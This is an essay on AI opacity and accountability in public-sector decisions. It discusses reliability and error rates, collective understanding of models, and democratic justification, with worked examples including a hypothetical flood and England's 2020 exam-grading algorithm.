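It is also hard to see how human officials reach their decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making is far from transparent, and argue that AI does little worse in some respects and better in others. They worry that some proposed rules hold machines to a higher standard than is necessary or helpful. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research on this double standard by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

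Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument he opposes in two premises:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The first premise is plausible for a caseworker's thoughts, but less so for procedure and authority, which Lazar says officials can show without revealing what they think. The second premise seems weaker. If people and machines are equally hard to understand, an agency may have reason to demand more from both. They may also be opaque in different ways. The claimant has spent her life around other people and can guess how a tired or prejudiced caseworker might go wrong, but she has no similar experience to help her guess how a model that combines three hundred items might fail.

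Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should meet higher standards than people in two kinds of situation. Scale is one reason to agree with them, since a single model repeats the same mistake in every office, while a hundred caseworkers make different ones. A reliabilist can answer that scale also makes the model easier to test. An agency can run it on ten thousand old files in an afternoon, far more than a caseworker could work through. The agency may therefore know much more about the model's error rate than about its own staff's. This is an advantage, though it depends on what the error rate covers.

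### A 95% success rate, with numbers

Suppose the agency tests its model on 10,000 past claims that senior caseworkers have carefully decided again. The model's decision matches theirs in 9,500 cases, or 95%. Two hundred of the claimants have irregular earnings, and the model's decision matches the caseworkers' for only 160 of them, or 80%.

| Claimants | Cases | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
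| Irregular earnings | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 9,340 | 460 | 95.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

A person with irregular earnings has a one in five chance of a wrong decision, compared with about one in 21 for everyone else. This group makes up 2% of the cases but 8% of the errors. If the agency raised its accuracy for the group to 95%, getting 190 of the 200 cases right, its overall score would rise only from 95% to 95.3%. The model could even be wrong about all 200 people and still score 95% overall, as long as it was right about 9,500 of the others.

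Anyone who calls a system reliable therefore has to say for whom it is reliable and how reliable it needs to be. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs "most of the time", which settles neither point. An algorithm that is right 80% of the time would meet this definition. An error rate that is fine for sorting mail may be too high for deciding who gets help with rent.

Philosophers call a more general version of this the generality problem. Every decision belongs to many classes of decision, and each class has its own success rate. The claimant has irregular earnings, but she may also be a single parent who moved recently, and the model might do better or worse for people who are all three. A narrower group resembles her more closely but provides less evidence. If the model was right in 160 of 200 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate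 runs from about 74% to 85%. If it was right in 16 of 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to be much use to her.

A reliabilist can fairly point out that the agency found the problem by counting, without understanding the model. The agency can do the same for other groups, and it can send claims from people with irregular earnings to a caseworker. But somebody had to think of counting that group. An engineer who could see how the model treats monthly income might have suspected trouble before the agency refused anyone.

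### When conditions change

A test also measures a model's reliability only under the conditions of that test. Suppose work becomes less secure, and the number of people with irregular earnings rises from 200 to 2,000 in every 10,000 claimants. If the model and its success rate for each group stay the same, it will now decide correctly for 1,600 of these people and about 7,624 of the other 8,000. Its overall success rate drops from 95% to 92%, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 500 to about 776.

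A system can also become less reliable when it moves to another country. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though reporters found that many of the claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, what local doctors thought best. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. He regards any justification based on reliability as provisional, so trust in a system that keeps failing is no longer justified.

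The practical answer is to keep testing, as London recommends. This works if testers soon learn the correct answers. A bank learns within months that a borrower has stopped paying, but the housing agency learns about a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals or a caseworker rechecks the file. By then, the claimant may have lost her home. Knowing how a model works can shorten the delay. If engineers know that it depends heavily on one box on the application form, they can predict errors on the day the form changes.

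### When the test measures the wrong thing

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos, some of them of people convicted of crimes or wanted by police. It learned to separate these from the rest by facial features, scoring 0.954 on a standard measure, the probability that it ranks a random photo from one group above a random photo from the other. Durán reads the score as about 95% accuracy, which is a different measure. To check that the network hadn't just memorised the photos, Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained it. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing.

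Durán thinks Wu and Zhang still had no justification for calling anyone a criminal. What counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions, and their network used nothing from criminology, psychology or law. It could sort the photos they gave it, but that is a different task from recognising criminals. He adds that transparency wouldn't have justified the claim either, because knowing exactly which facial features the network used would give nobody a reason to believe that those features reveal criminality.

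He answers the objection by saying that accuracy is only part of reliability, and that Wu and Zhang's network fails on the second type of indicator. The reply works, but it makes the theory more demanding, because applying the second indicator requires knowing what the labels stand for and whether the inputs could plausibly bear on them. That is close to requiring an explanation of why the model should work.

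A case from medicine is less clear-cut. Rich Caruana and his colleagues (2015) studied a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could read the weight on asthma and correct it. London, by contrast, thinks the network was right about who would die given the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a question nobody had tested it on.

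The housing agency faces this risk because the vendor trained its model on past claims. If officials used to refuse people with irregular earnings too readily, the model has learned to do the same. A test against the old decisions would then count each repeated mistake as a success. This is why senior caseworkers decided the claims again in the example above.

### What an error rate cannot tell the claimant

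Suppose the agency wrongly refuses one of the 200 and tells her that its system is right 95% of the time. That doesn't tell her whether her refusal was an error or what to say in an appeal. The 80% figure for her group is more informative and gives her reason to suspect an error, but no argument against the decision. Because she is contesting her own refusal rather than the system's overall accuracy, she needs to know that the model treated one good month as her normal income.

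Durán and Jongsma accept part of this. They hold that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but not, by itself, in acting on it. In their example, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups trust the prediction and put safety first, so its reliability can't settle what they should do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, welcome this restriction but still see reasons for fear. Durán and Jongsma want doctors to discuss the options with patients, and think doctors can do this without being able to explain the algorithm. That seems right for treatment, which the patient can refuse. But the claimant has no choice about the agency's decision, and she often wants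 to discuss the very thing that can't be seen in the model.

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, try to fill this gap with institutional oversight. They propose that agencies remove accidental opacity, such as poor documentation, and address the opacity that comes with complex models through audits, ethics boards, outside certification and explanations suited to each person's role. They argue that people trust vaccines without knowing the biochemistry because they trust the bodies that oversee vaccines. The proposal is theoretical and supported by illustrative examples instead of trials.

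One of those illustrations is a welfare agency whose automated refusals come without explanation. After an independent audit, the agency starts to give specific reasons for each refusal, with references to the rules and a clear way to appeal. The system is as complex as before, and claimants can now contest its decisions. But they can do so because the agency gives them reasons, which testing could not have supplied.

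## The case that a group can understand what no member does

An agency can only give reasons that somebody knows, but that knowledge may be divided among several people. At the housing agency, a lawyer might know the eligibility rules, a statistician how the scores behave, and an engineer at the vendor how the software works. Scientists often work like this too. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics article with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at particular numbers in the article. Hardwig thought it absurd to conclude that nobody knew the result. He argued that either a person can know something based on evidence that only other people have, or the group knows it.

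Understanding seems harder to share than knowledge. A physicist can learn a result from a colleague she trusts, but many philosophers doubt that she can understand it just by hearing it, because she has to grasp for herself how the parts fit together. If an explanation is too big for any one person to grasp, either it fails as an explanation or a group can somehow grasp it.

### Two accounts of group understanding

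Boyd (2019) argues in *Group Understanding* that a person understands why something is so only if they have the claim and the reasons for it in mind, are right about them, and grasp how the reasons support the claim. People often talk as if groups could do this. For example, one neuroscientist said that a working group at the US National Institutes of Health understood how the culture of science enables harassment. People also consult groups as experts, and groups do things that seem to take more understanding than any member has. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the crew of the USS Palau brought the ship safely to anchor after a serious malfunction, though nobody on the bridge, not even the captain or the navigator, could have done it alone. Philosophers use the case to argue that the crew as a group knew how to do it, and Boyd thinks similar reasoning supports group understanding.

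He compares a deflationary account, on which a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members do, with an inflationary account, on which whether the group understands does not depend solely on whether its members do.

The deflationary account is simpler, but it doesn't work well for groups whose members understand different things. Boyd imagines two historians who disagree about why Rome fell. One blames barbarian invasions and the other blames corruption. In the example, either cause would have been enough, so each historian is partly right and understands the event to some degree. But as a pair they can't give a consistent explanation, and anyone who consulted them would be confused. Boyd concludes that the pair doesn't understand the event, even though each historian does. This seems right while they are deadlocked, but their explanations are compatible, so one good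 argument might give them the full account.

The other difficulty is how to count. Suppose heavy rain and poor maintenance together caused a dyke to fail, and three people investigate.

| Investigator | Was rain a cause? | Was maintenance a cause? | Were both causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three vote on each cause separately, they accept both, but if they vote on the whole explanation, they reject it by two to one. Boyd adapts this puzzle from the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on group belief. Both ways of voting seem reasonable, so a deflationist has to explain why one of them determines what the group understands.

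### How a group could grasp something

An inflationist doesn't need to count votes but has to explain how a group can grasp something that no member grasps. Boyd calls this the problem of distributed grasping and answers it with an analogy. A man falls into a river, and a friend throws him a rope. The current is too strong for one person, so three more people grab the rope, and together they pull him out. None of the four could have held the rope alone, but there is nothing mysterious about the group holding it.

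In Boyd's definition, a group grasps a claim and the reasons for it when both are present somewhere in the group and the members rely on one another. Each member must recognise that they are contributing to a shared goal and that they couldn't reach it alone. The reliance must be mutual, so if one student does a whole group project, she understands the subject but the group doesn't. In a large laboratory, where most people never meet, it is enough that members rely on their own team and the teams rely on one another.

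Boyd tests the definition on two garages with equally good specialists. At the first, the mechanics trust each other and pass each car along in a set order. At the second, they don't get along, look at cars haphazardly and keep redoing each other's checks. Both fix cars, though the second takes longer. Then a car arrives with an odd noise caused by its brakes and wheel alignment together. Boyd thinks the first garage could find the cause, explain it to the owner and expect similar faults in future, while the second might get rid of the noise without ever knowing what caused it.

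One might object that the first garage only produces understanding, which some individual then has. Boyd replies that no mechanic there understands the whole car, so if anything has that understanding, it must be the garage. This assumes that a complete understanding exists. A sceptic could say that each mechanic has a partial understanding, and that these are together enough to fix cars. Boyd's better evidence is that a sensible customer would defer to the garage about the whole car but not to any single mechanic.

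The example also depends on the mechanics talking to each other, which is how they find the noise. Boyd's definition requires only that they rely on each other, and people can do that without talking. A brake specialist who fully trusts the alignment specialist may check her own part, find nothing wrong and pass the car on.

### When a group's view differs from its members' views

Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, gives a different argument for collective understanding. People understand the world through theories, models, maps and the like. On her account, someone understands a phenomenon if they reasonably endorse one of these, it is intelligible to them, and it can give them accurate information. Endorsing a theory means taking it as a good guide to reality, which is more than temporarily going along with it. To show that a group can understand what no member does, she needs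 a group that endorses the right theory when none of its members do.

Malfatti's first example is a panel of experts on COVID-19 who each favour a different account of the disease. They have to recommend a treatment quickly, so they adopt the account that is everyone's second choice, and it turns out to be right. Malfatti admits that this looks like luck, since another voting procedure could easily have given another answer. In her second example, a school's science teachers all privately deny that people are changing the climate. The principal asks them to run an information desk, and they agree that as a group they should follow the scientific consensus. They study the theory and answer the students' questions correctly. Malfatti argues that the group endorses the theory and so understands climate change, although no individual teacher does, because none of them believes the theory.

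Even if she is right, the example helps little with systems that nobody can follow. The teachers can each follow the whole theory of climate change but aren't committed to it, whereas the housing agency's staff may be fully committed to a model that none of them can follow.

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, equates understanding a subject with having enough of the relevant abilities, because we judge understanding by what people can do. A teacher cannot look into a student's mind, so she judges whether the student understands geometry by whether he can recover from a mistake, rephrase a proof or say what would follow if the figure were different. Groups clearly have abilities, so for Delarivière the difficulty is deciding when to credit them to the group and when to its members. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether treating the group as a single thinker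 with its own beliefs, aims and methods helps to explain and predict what it does.

He applies the test to three imaginary groups that sit the same exam. In the first, randomly chosen people each add their own answers to one paper. The result is a jumble, and treating the group as one thinker explains nothing. The second group writes down whatever most of its members agree on. Its paper is coherent, but anyone could predict it just as well by asking the majority. The third group is a whole planet whose citizens each act as one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet passes, and nobody could explain its answers from the citizens' beliefs about the subject, since they may have none.

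Delarivière concludes that a group understands in its own right when there is no straightforward way to trace its views back to its members' views. This comes in degrees. If one person thinks 3 + 2 is 4, another thinks it is 6, and they report the average, their answer of 5 is new, but anyone can see where it came from. He doesn't say whether any real group qualifies.

By his test, the groups with the best claim to an understanding of their own are those whose answers are hardest to trace to any member. This is awkward for public bodies, because an official who asked such a group for its reasons would find them about as opaque as the model's.

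### Whether talk of communities understanding is only loose talk

Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, think philosophers can explain all this without treating communities as thinkers. They take "the medical community understands how a virus spreads" as a convenient but imprecise way of saying that at least one member understands it, partly because of the community's shared work and practices, and that this understanding has gone out through the community's normal channels. They call the view fictionalist because such sentences can be useful and appropriate even if no community literally understands anything.

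Their test case is Copernicus, who in 1543 published his theory that the planets orbit the sun, when most astronomers rejected it. They think it is acceptable, though odd-sounding, to say that the astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543. It sounds odd because listeners normally infer from "The community understands this" that any member could acquire that understanding. A speaker can cancel the inference by adding that few astronomers at the time were in a position to appreciate the theory.

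The same inference could mislead people about a public body. Suppose the housing agency says it understands its scoring model, but only one engineer does. The claim may be acceptable as loose talk, but it suggests that a caseworker could get an explanation when she needs one, which may not be true if the engineer has left.

Khalifa and Goldberg disagree most clearly with Boyd and Malfatti about cases where no individual understands. On the fictionalist view, it would not be appropriate to say that the community understands in such cases. But Khalifa and Goldberg argue only that fictionalism does at least as well as its rivals, and they limit it to whole disciplines, explicitly taking no position on laboratories or other small groups. Their argument therefore doesn't cover Boyd's garage, a small group that is probably the best example on the other side.

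### A working definition

Engineers don't need to settle whether a group can think. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) defines collective understanding as something a group can do, and explicitly declines to assume that organisations have minds. A group has this ability when its members have complementary understanding, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can maintain or renew all this when the evidence or the membership changes.

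The definition doesn't require any member to understand everything, or all the members to agree. It does exclude some things that organisations like to count as understanding. A folder containing the right answer is only a resource until people can connect the answer to what they know. Giving a correct answer, feeling confident or finding an explanation clear doesn't show understanding on its own either. The definition is more demanding than Boyd's, because people who rely on one another may still be unable to combine what each of them knows.

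### Why the understanding should be human

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, ask what would be left for human scientists if AI were more accurate, less biased and more efficient than they are. They answer that one indispensable aim of science is a collective and durable human understanding of the world. It is collective because no one person can hold it, and durable only if each generation passes on the ability to understand as well as the results. They want the scientific community to be able to explain, challenge and reject its claims, and to keep the necessary skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system. They credit Boyd with warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything, so they require the human members to grasp it between them.

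Hardwig points out that scientists have always depended on experts they can't check, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that depending on AI is different. When a physicist trusts a colleague, someone still understands the result and can be questioned and held to account. If she trusts an AI result that no human understands, the community has no such person. They admit that science loses understanding all the time, and that few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. But when scientists stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and teachers. AI can take over both a task and the checking of it without anyone keeping the knowledge that scientists used to have.

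Heidari and Mohseni argue that counting AI systems as members of the community would not close the gap. The systems could explain and criticise claims like anyone else, and their understanding would be part of the community's, but it would not be human understanding. Heidari and Mohseni say a society needs people who understand the world if it is to make its own predictions and dispute what it is told. If only AI systems understood the world, people would have control without understanding, and they can't correct what they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni add that AI systems don't currently answer to professional norms, can't be sanctioned as members are and stake no reputation on their claims. They would reconsider this second point if future systems can take responsibility for their claims. If someone could verify that AI shared human aims, they say, the practical need for human checks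 would matter less, but people would have just as much reason to value understanding for its own sake and to govern themselves. Heidari discloses that the AI model Claude drafted this argument from points she supplied, which the pair's rules allow as long as they can defend every claim in it.

The first half of the reply is partly true by definition, since nobody claims that an AI's understanding is human. The reply depends mostly on the argument about self-government, which is stronger for a public body than for pure mathematics. An agency that only machines understand has made decisions about people that no person can defend or correct, whereas a theorem that only machines understand takes no power away from anyone, at least until somebody builds on it. Delarivière's test, by contrast, doesn't depend on what a thinker is made of, so a mixed group of people and machines could pass it. Delarivière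 could agree with Heidari and Mohseni that such a group understands and still disagree with them about whether that is enough.

### Conditions for an adequate group explanation

Together these arguments suggest what an explanation has to achieve when a group receives it. It is adequate if it leaves the group in the following position:

1. For every part of the account, at least one person understands that part well enough to apply it to new cases.
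2. The members can find whoever holds each part, and can combine the parts to answer questions that no single part answers.
3. The combined account is faithful to the system, including at the points where the parts meet.
4. The members can challenge one another's parts and bring their disagreements into the open.
5. The group can still do all this after people leave or the system changes.

The list mostly follows Zhu and colleagues. It adds faithfulness, because Boyd and Malfatti both tie understanding to being right about the world, and its first condition requires people, for the reasons Heidari and Mohseni give. It leaves open whether the group itself understands. A fictionalist could read the five conditions as describing circumstances in which individuals are likely to understand.

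### Four specialists and a flood

A hypothetical water authority uses a model to decide how much water to release from a reservoir before a storm. Four specialists have each mastered one part of the model's rationale. A hydrologist knows how it forecasts the water coming in, a dam engineer knows how it limits the reservoir's level, a river engineer knows how it estimates what the channel through the town can carry, and an economist knows how it weighs different kinds of damage. They respect one another, and each can answer any question about their own part.

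One dry afternoon, with a storm on the way, the authority follows the model's advice and releases so much water that the lower town floods. The storm then brings exactly as much water as the best forecast predicted, and the reservoir could have held all of it without the release.

The reservoir can hold 100 million cubic metres and contained 70 million at the time. The best forecast was for another 28 million. The hydrologist's part of the model adds 25% to the forecast as a safety margin, which makes 35 million. The dam engineer's part also adds a safety margin by keeping 10 million of capacity empty, so the working limit is 90 million. Before the storm arrives, the river can carry 12 million through the town without flooding it.

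| Safety margins in use | Planned release (million m³) | Lower town |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 + 28 = 98, so no release | Dry |
| Forecast margin only | 70 + 35 − 100 = 5 | Dry |
| Reservoir margin only | 70 + 28 − 90 = 8 | Dry |
| Both | 70 + 35 − 90 = 15 | Floods |

Either margin alone would have been harmless, but together they meant releasing 3 million cubic metres more than the river could carry. If the authority had released only 12 million and the storm had brought the full 35 million, the reservoir would still have reached only 70 − 12 + 35 = 93 million. The model recommended releasing 15 million because the economist had put a huge penalty on exceeding the dam engineer's limit. She thought the dam was in danger above that level and didn't know that the limit already included a margin.

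The group meets the first condition, because each part has a member who understands it, but fails the second. If the mayor asks why the town flooded, she will get four correct reports, on inflow, reservoir levels, the channel and costs, but none will include the combination that caused the flood. The group also lacks a faithful account of the whole. If the four laid their reports side by side, they would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model floods the town only when the dam would otherwise be at risk. The dam engineer and the economist disagree about what the 90 million limit means, but they have never discussed it, so neither can challenge the other. Nobody has left yet, so the group's ability to renew itself is untested, but it has no such account to pass on to new members.

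The four rely on one another in Boyd's sense, because they share a goal and each knows that they couldn't run the reservoir alone. He could reply that the reasons for the flood aren't present in the group, since nobody has connected them. But someone in the group already knows each fact in the explanation, and Boyd deliberately leaves open what it takes for a group to hold reasons. His definition can't settle the case until he adds something about combining the parts.

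The easiest fix is for each specialist to write down what their part takes from the others and assumes about them. The economist would write "the dam is in danger above 90 million", and the dam engineer would correct her. The four should then practise together on imaginary storms, including some that change several parts at once, predicting the model's recommendation before they run it. The hydrologist and the dam engineer alone might notice that their margins add up to a release of 15 million, but they wouldn't know that this was too much for the river.

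This practice gets harder as teams grow. Four specialists can form 11 combinations of two or more people, few enough to work through, but ten can form 1,013. A larger team has to choose which combinations to examine, preferably starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm, or work in smaller groups that report to one another, as in Boyd's large laboratory.

To keep the account usable when someone leaves, the authority could use what Zhu and colleagues call a tested handover. Before new people take over, they have to find and combine the expertise they need, explain what the account covers, apply it, and say which questions remain open. A new economist might work with the other three to explain the flood, then predict what the model would do if silt reduced the river's capacity to 7 million. Zhu and colleagues warn that passing such a test doesn't prove full understanding. They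 worked out their proposals on two hypothetical cases and didn't measure anyone's understanding, so experiments still need to show how much explanations improve a group's judgement.

After these repairs, each of the four could probably follow the table above and explain the flood without having learned the others' specialities. This partly supports the fictionalists, because the group now works better largely because its members understand how their parts fit together, which none of them did before. But nobody has to master the whole model, and the hydrologist still couldn't defend the dam engineer's limit if a stranger questioned it. The group needs all four members to answer such questions, and the authority still has to decide whether to keep both margins and what reasons it owes the residents.

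The group's understanding depends on the model's rationale dividing into parts that people can master. Suppose the authority replaced the model with a single neural network trained on thousands of past storms. The network might contain no separate forecast for the hydrologist to explain and no limit for the dam engineer to defend. The four could still run it on imaginary storms and look for patterns in its recommendations. But they would be studying its behavior without knowing its rationale, and adding a fifth specialist would not fix that.

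## The case for justifying the whole system to the public

If the water authority switched to a single neural network, nobody could explain a particular release of water. The authority could still say what it had trained the network to minimise, how it had weighed a flooded home against a flooded warehouse, and which streets now flooded more often. In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, Zeynep Pamuk (2025) argues that citizens need this kind of information most. She calls it a system-level justification, and she reaches her conclusion by asking who gains power from each kind of explanation.

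### How useful advice can make people dependent

If a refused claimant learns that two more months of rent receipts would have changed the outcome, she can collect them. But she has to take this advice on authority, because a counterfactual explanation of this kind doesn't give the reasons for the rule or show how reliable it is. Someone also has to choose which advice to give, since existing methods usually find only a few of the changes that would reverse a decision, and some of the best look for just one. Pamuk considers it paternalistic for the software to pick whatever its designers think is best for the claimant, but picking the smallest change or a random one may ignore her interests. However the change is chosen, the advice makes her more able to reach her goal but also gives the state more power over how she lives.

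Pamuk imagines parents whose child the state has removed. They ask what would bring the child back, and an algorithm's answer is to keep appointments, quit drinking or move house. They would hardly dare refuse, and they couldn't ask why moving house would help. Social workers give such advice too, but parents can argue with them, and their advice is more likely to make sense to the parents. Pamuk adds that people who comply make the algorithm more accurate, which makes it harder to reform. That seems true only when the change matters in itself. If families move because their postcode counts against them in the model, and nothing else changes, the postcode will predict less than it used to.

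Parents who get no advice are even worse off, and Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual lets people achieve more. She objects that the counterfactual puts all the responsibility on the parents, who learn how to satisfy the system but not how to challenge it.

### Disclosure and the experts who interpret it

Pamuk uses "transparency" to cover both technical disclosure and post hoc explanations, such as a chart of the inputs that counted most. She thinks this material gives the public too much detail and too little help in making sense of it, so someone has to select, simplify and translate it. Officials often don't understand the systems they use and therefore hire experts, frequently from the company that built the system. Those experts decide which parts of the model to represent closely, and when they check it for bias, they also decide what counts as bias. They are unelected, and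 the usual ways of holding officials to account don't apply to them.

Even a public that understood the disclosures might be unable to do anything about them. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) describe ten limits of transparency and criticise the assumption that whoever can see inside a system can govern it. Exposure influences people who fear shame or punishment, but companies that trade in personal data have so far resisted calls for openness. An organisation can also comply with a disclosure order while hiding the incriminating page among hundreds of reams of printed records. Access doesn't guarantee understanding either. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the system couldn't say precisely where the fault lay. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions around the code as well as the code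 itself.

One remedy is to set up bodies that can understand disclosures and act on them. Pamuk warns that these bodies become powerful intermediaries that somebody must hold to account. Her own proposal still relies partly on experts, who have to calculate a system's effects before officials can defend them. But residents can check a count of flooded streets against what they have seen, which they can't do with a chart of a network's inputs.

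### What officials would have to defend

Pamuk distinguishes five aspects of a decision that a public body could justify. For the housing agency they would be:

1. why this claimant's refusal was appropriate
2. why the rule that turns files into decisions is acceptable
3. why the agency set the system up to optimise a particular measure, such as agreement with experienced caseworkers
4. how developers trained the model to meet that measure, and how well it does so
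5. what the system does to society, including who gains, who loses and how it changes relations between groups

Counterfactuals and technical disclosure deal with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the last three, where they can connect technical choices to moral and political values. Unlike Coglianese and Lehr, she doesn't give up on intuitive explanations. People can still understand the agency's aims and how it treats different groups, even if nobody can understand the link between an input and a refusal.

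Citizens can judge a good deal at this level. Suppose the agency is choosing between two score thresholds, and tests on 10,000 past claims give these results:

| Threshold | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful awards | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 300 | 200 | 95% |
| Lower | 100 | 600 | 93% |

The lower threshold spares 200 people a wrongful refusal and gives 400 others support they don't qualify for. An agency that optimises only for accuracy will choose the higher one. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrongful award should prefer the lower one. People can argue about how to weigh the two errors without knowing how the model combines three hundred items, and no further test of the model would settle the question.

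The officials who buy and use a system owe the public as a whole a justification for it, and they can call on its designers to defend particular choices. To say what standards apply, Pamuk borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In *forensic* accountability, an assessor compares someone's conduct with existing norms, as a court does. In *agent-centred* accountability, an agent answers to the people it works for, and they decide what to judge it by. Pamuk thinks the forensic kind suits systems that merely apply existing law. But machine learning finds new patterns that divide people into winners and losers, much as a change to welfare benefits would, and citizens judge such changes politically.

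Officials would therefore appeal to values such as fairness or freedom, using their own party's interpretation if necessary. They would do so in legislative hearings, public consultations and the press, where people can question and penalise them. This happens after the system has started to affect people. Pamuk says full democratic control would also give the public a say in the system's design.

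### Grades for exams that nobody sat

In March 2020 the education secretary cancelled England's summer exams because of COVID-19, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to arrange grades without them. It described its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. A model then predicted each school's spread of grates in the subject from its past results, adjusted for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams, and the teachers' ranking determined which student got which grade.

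Suppose a school's chemistry class of twenty usually earned one A and no A*, and this year's class had earlier results similar to those of past classes. The top student would probably get the A, even if her teacher expected an A*. For small groups, the model relied more on teachers' grades, which tended to be generous.

Pamuk reports that almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and that good students at large state schools were marked down the most. She thinks those students would have learned from counterfactuals only that they had to work even harder. A list of variables and weights would have shown that school size mattered, but not whether it should. The government's explanation of its aims helped more, because people could connect its wish to limit grade inflation with the students who lost out. They complained that the education system was favouring private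 schools yet again. Pamuk considers this a political objection that a forensic approach would miss, since the model broke no law and met Lazar's procedural conditions.

On results day, Ofqual had defended all three aspects that Pamuk puts first. It said that using teachers' grades alone would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year, and that students whose schools graded strictly would have lost out to students whose schools graded generously. In tests on 2019 data, the model's predictions were within one grade of the actual result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual also found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

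The public rejected this defence, which is consistent with Pamuk's view that a justification should give people something to contest. A statistician may consider "within one grade" accurate, but a student can lose a university place over one grade.

Critics may have been partly wrong about who lost, though. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compares the teachers' grades with the model's for three groups of students by socio-economic status. These are the lowest and highest groups:

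| Students | A* from teachers | A* from model | C or above from teachers | C or above from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest status | 9.9% | 5.7% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest status | 14.3% | 8.5% | 89.3% | 81.0% |

The better-off group lost more A*s, while the worse-off group lost more grades of C or above. Ofqual cautioned against firm conclusions, partly because research suggests that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades by more. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a later review of all four UK nations by the Office for Statistics Regulation, reported that attainment gaps had not widened, according to the regulators' analyses, but that a key cause of the anger was people's belief that the grades disadvantaged poorer students.

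These figures are broken down by students' background, not by type of school, so they don't refute the complaint about private schools. They also don't show that an excellent student at a school with poor past results was graded fairly. But they suggest that the public can punish officials for an effect that is smaller than people believe, or that nobody has measured properly.

Pamuk says the government's explanations triggered the protests, but this is hard to establish. According to Times Higher Education's *Top DfE civil servant to step down after English exams fiasco* (2020), the algorithm led to more than a quarter of a million downgraded results. People would probably have protested against those downgrades without any explanation. The Royal Statistical Society blamed a lack of transparency for much of the distress, as AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed*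 (2020) reported. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that regulators had published their full methods only on results day. Ofqual's report was 319 pages long, with a five-page summary. The justification probably helped people decide what to object to, but it came too late for anyone to object before the harm was done.

Results came out on 13 August, and four days later Ofqual (2020) announced that it would use the teachers' grades instead. Students received whichever grade was higher, the teacher's or the model's (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned, and a day later the government sacked Jonathan Slater, the chief civil servant at the Department for Education. A civil service union accused the prime minister's office of discarding officials to keep scrutiny away from the government (BBC News, *Chief education civil servant Jonathan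 Slater sacked after exams row*). The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm" (Press Association, *Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on ‘mutant algorithm’*, 2020).

Pamuk thinks the public could establish "a clear chain of responsibility". Yet the education secretary had asked for grades to follow the pattern of other years, and officials were the ones who lost their jobs.

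### An open tool and a secretive policy

Few public bodies have disclosed as much as Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates a risk score from welfare, health, court and jail records. Call screeners use the score and their own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator. According to Pamuk, the county published much of its data and its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the screeners at work.

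Experts still disagree about whether the tool is fair. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a county-commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and thought the screeners had reduced these disparities only because the screeners mistrusted the scores. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the tool discriminates against poor families.

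Pamuk wants county officials to defend their goals and trade-offs in a forum that the affected families can reach. This would help with part of the dispute, because families could say whether they care more about equal rates of investigation or equal rates of error, and experts have no special authority on that. But a public hearing can't establish whether the screeners corrected the tool's mistakes, which is a factual question.

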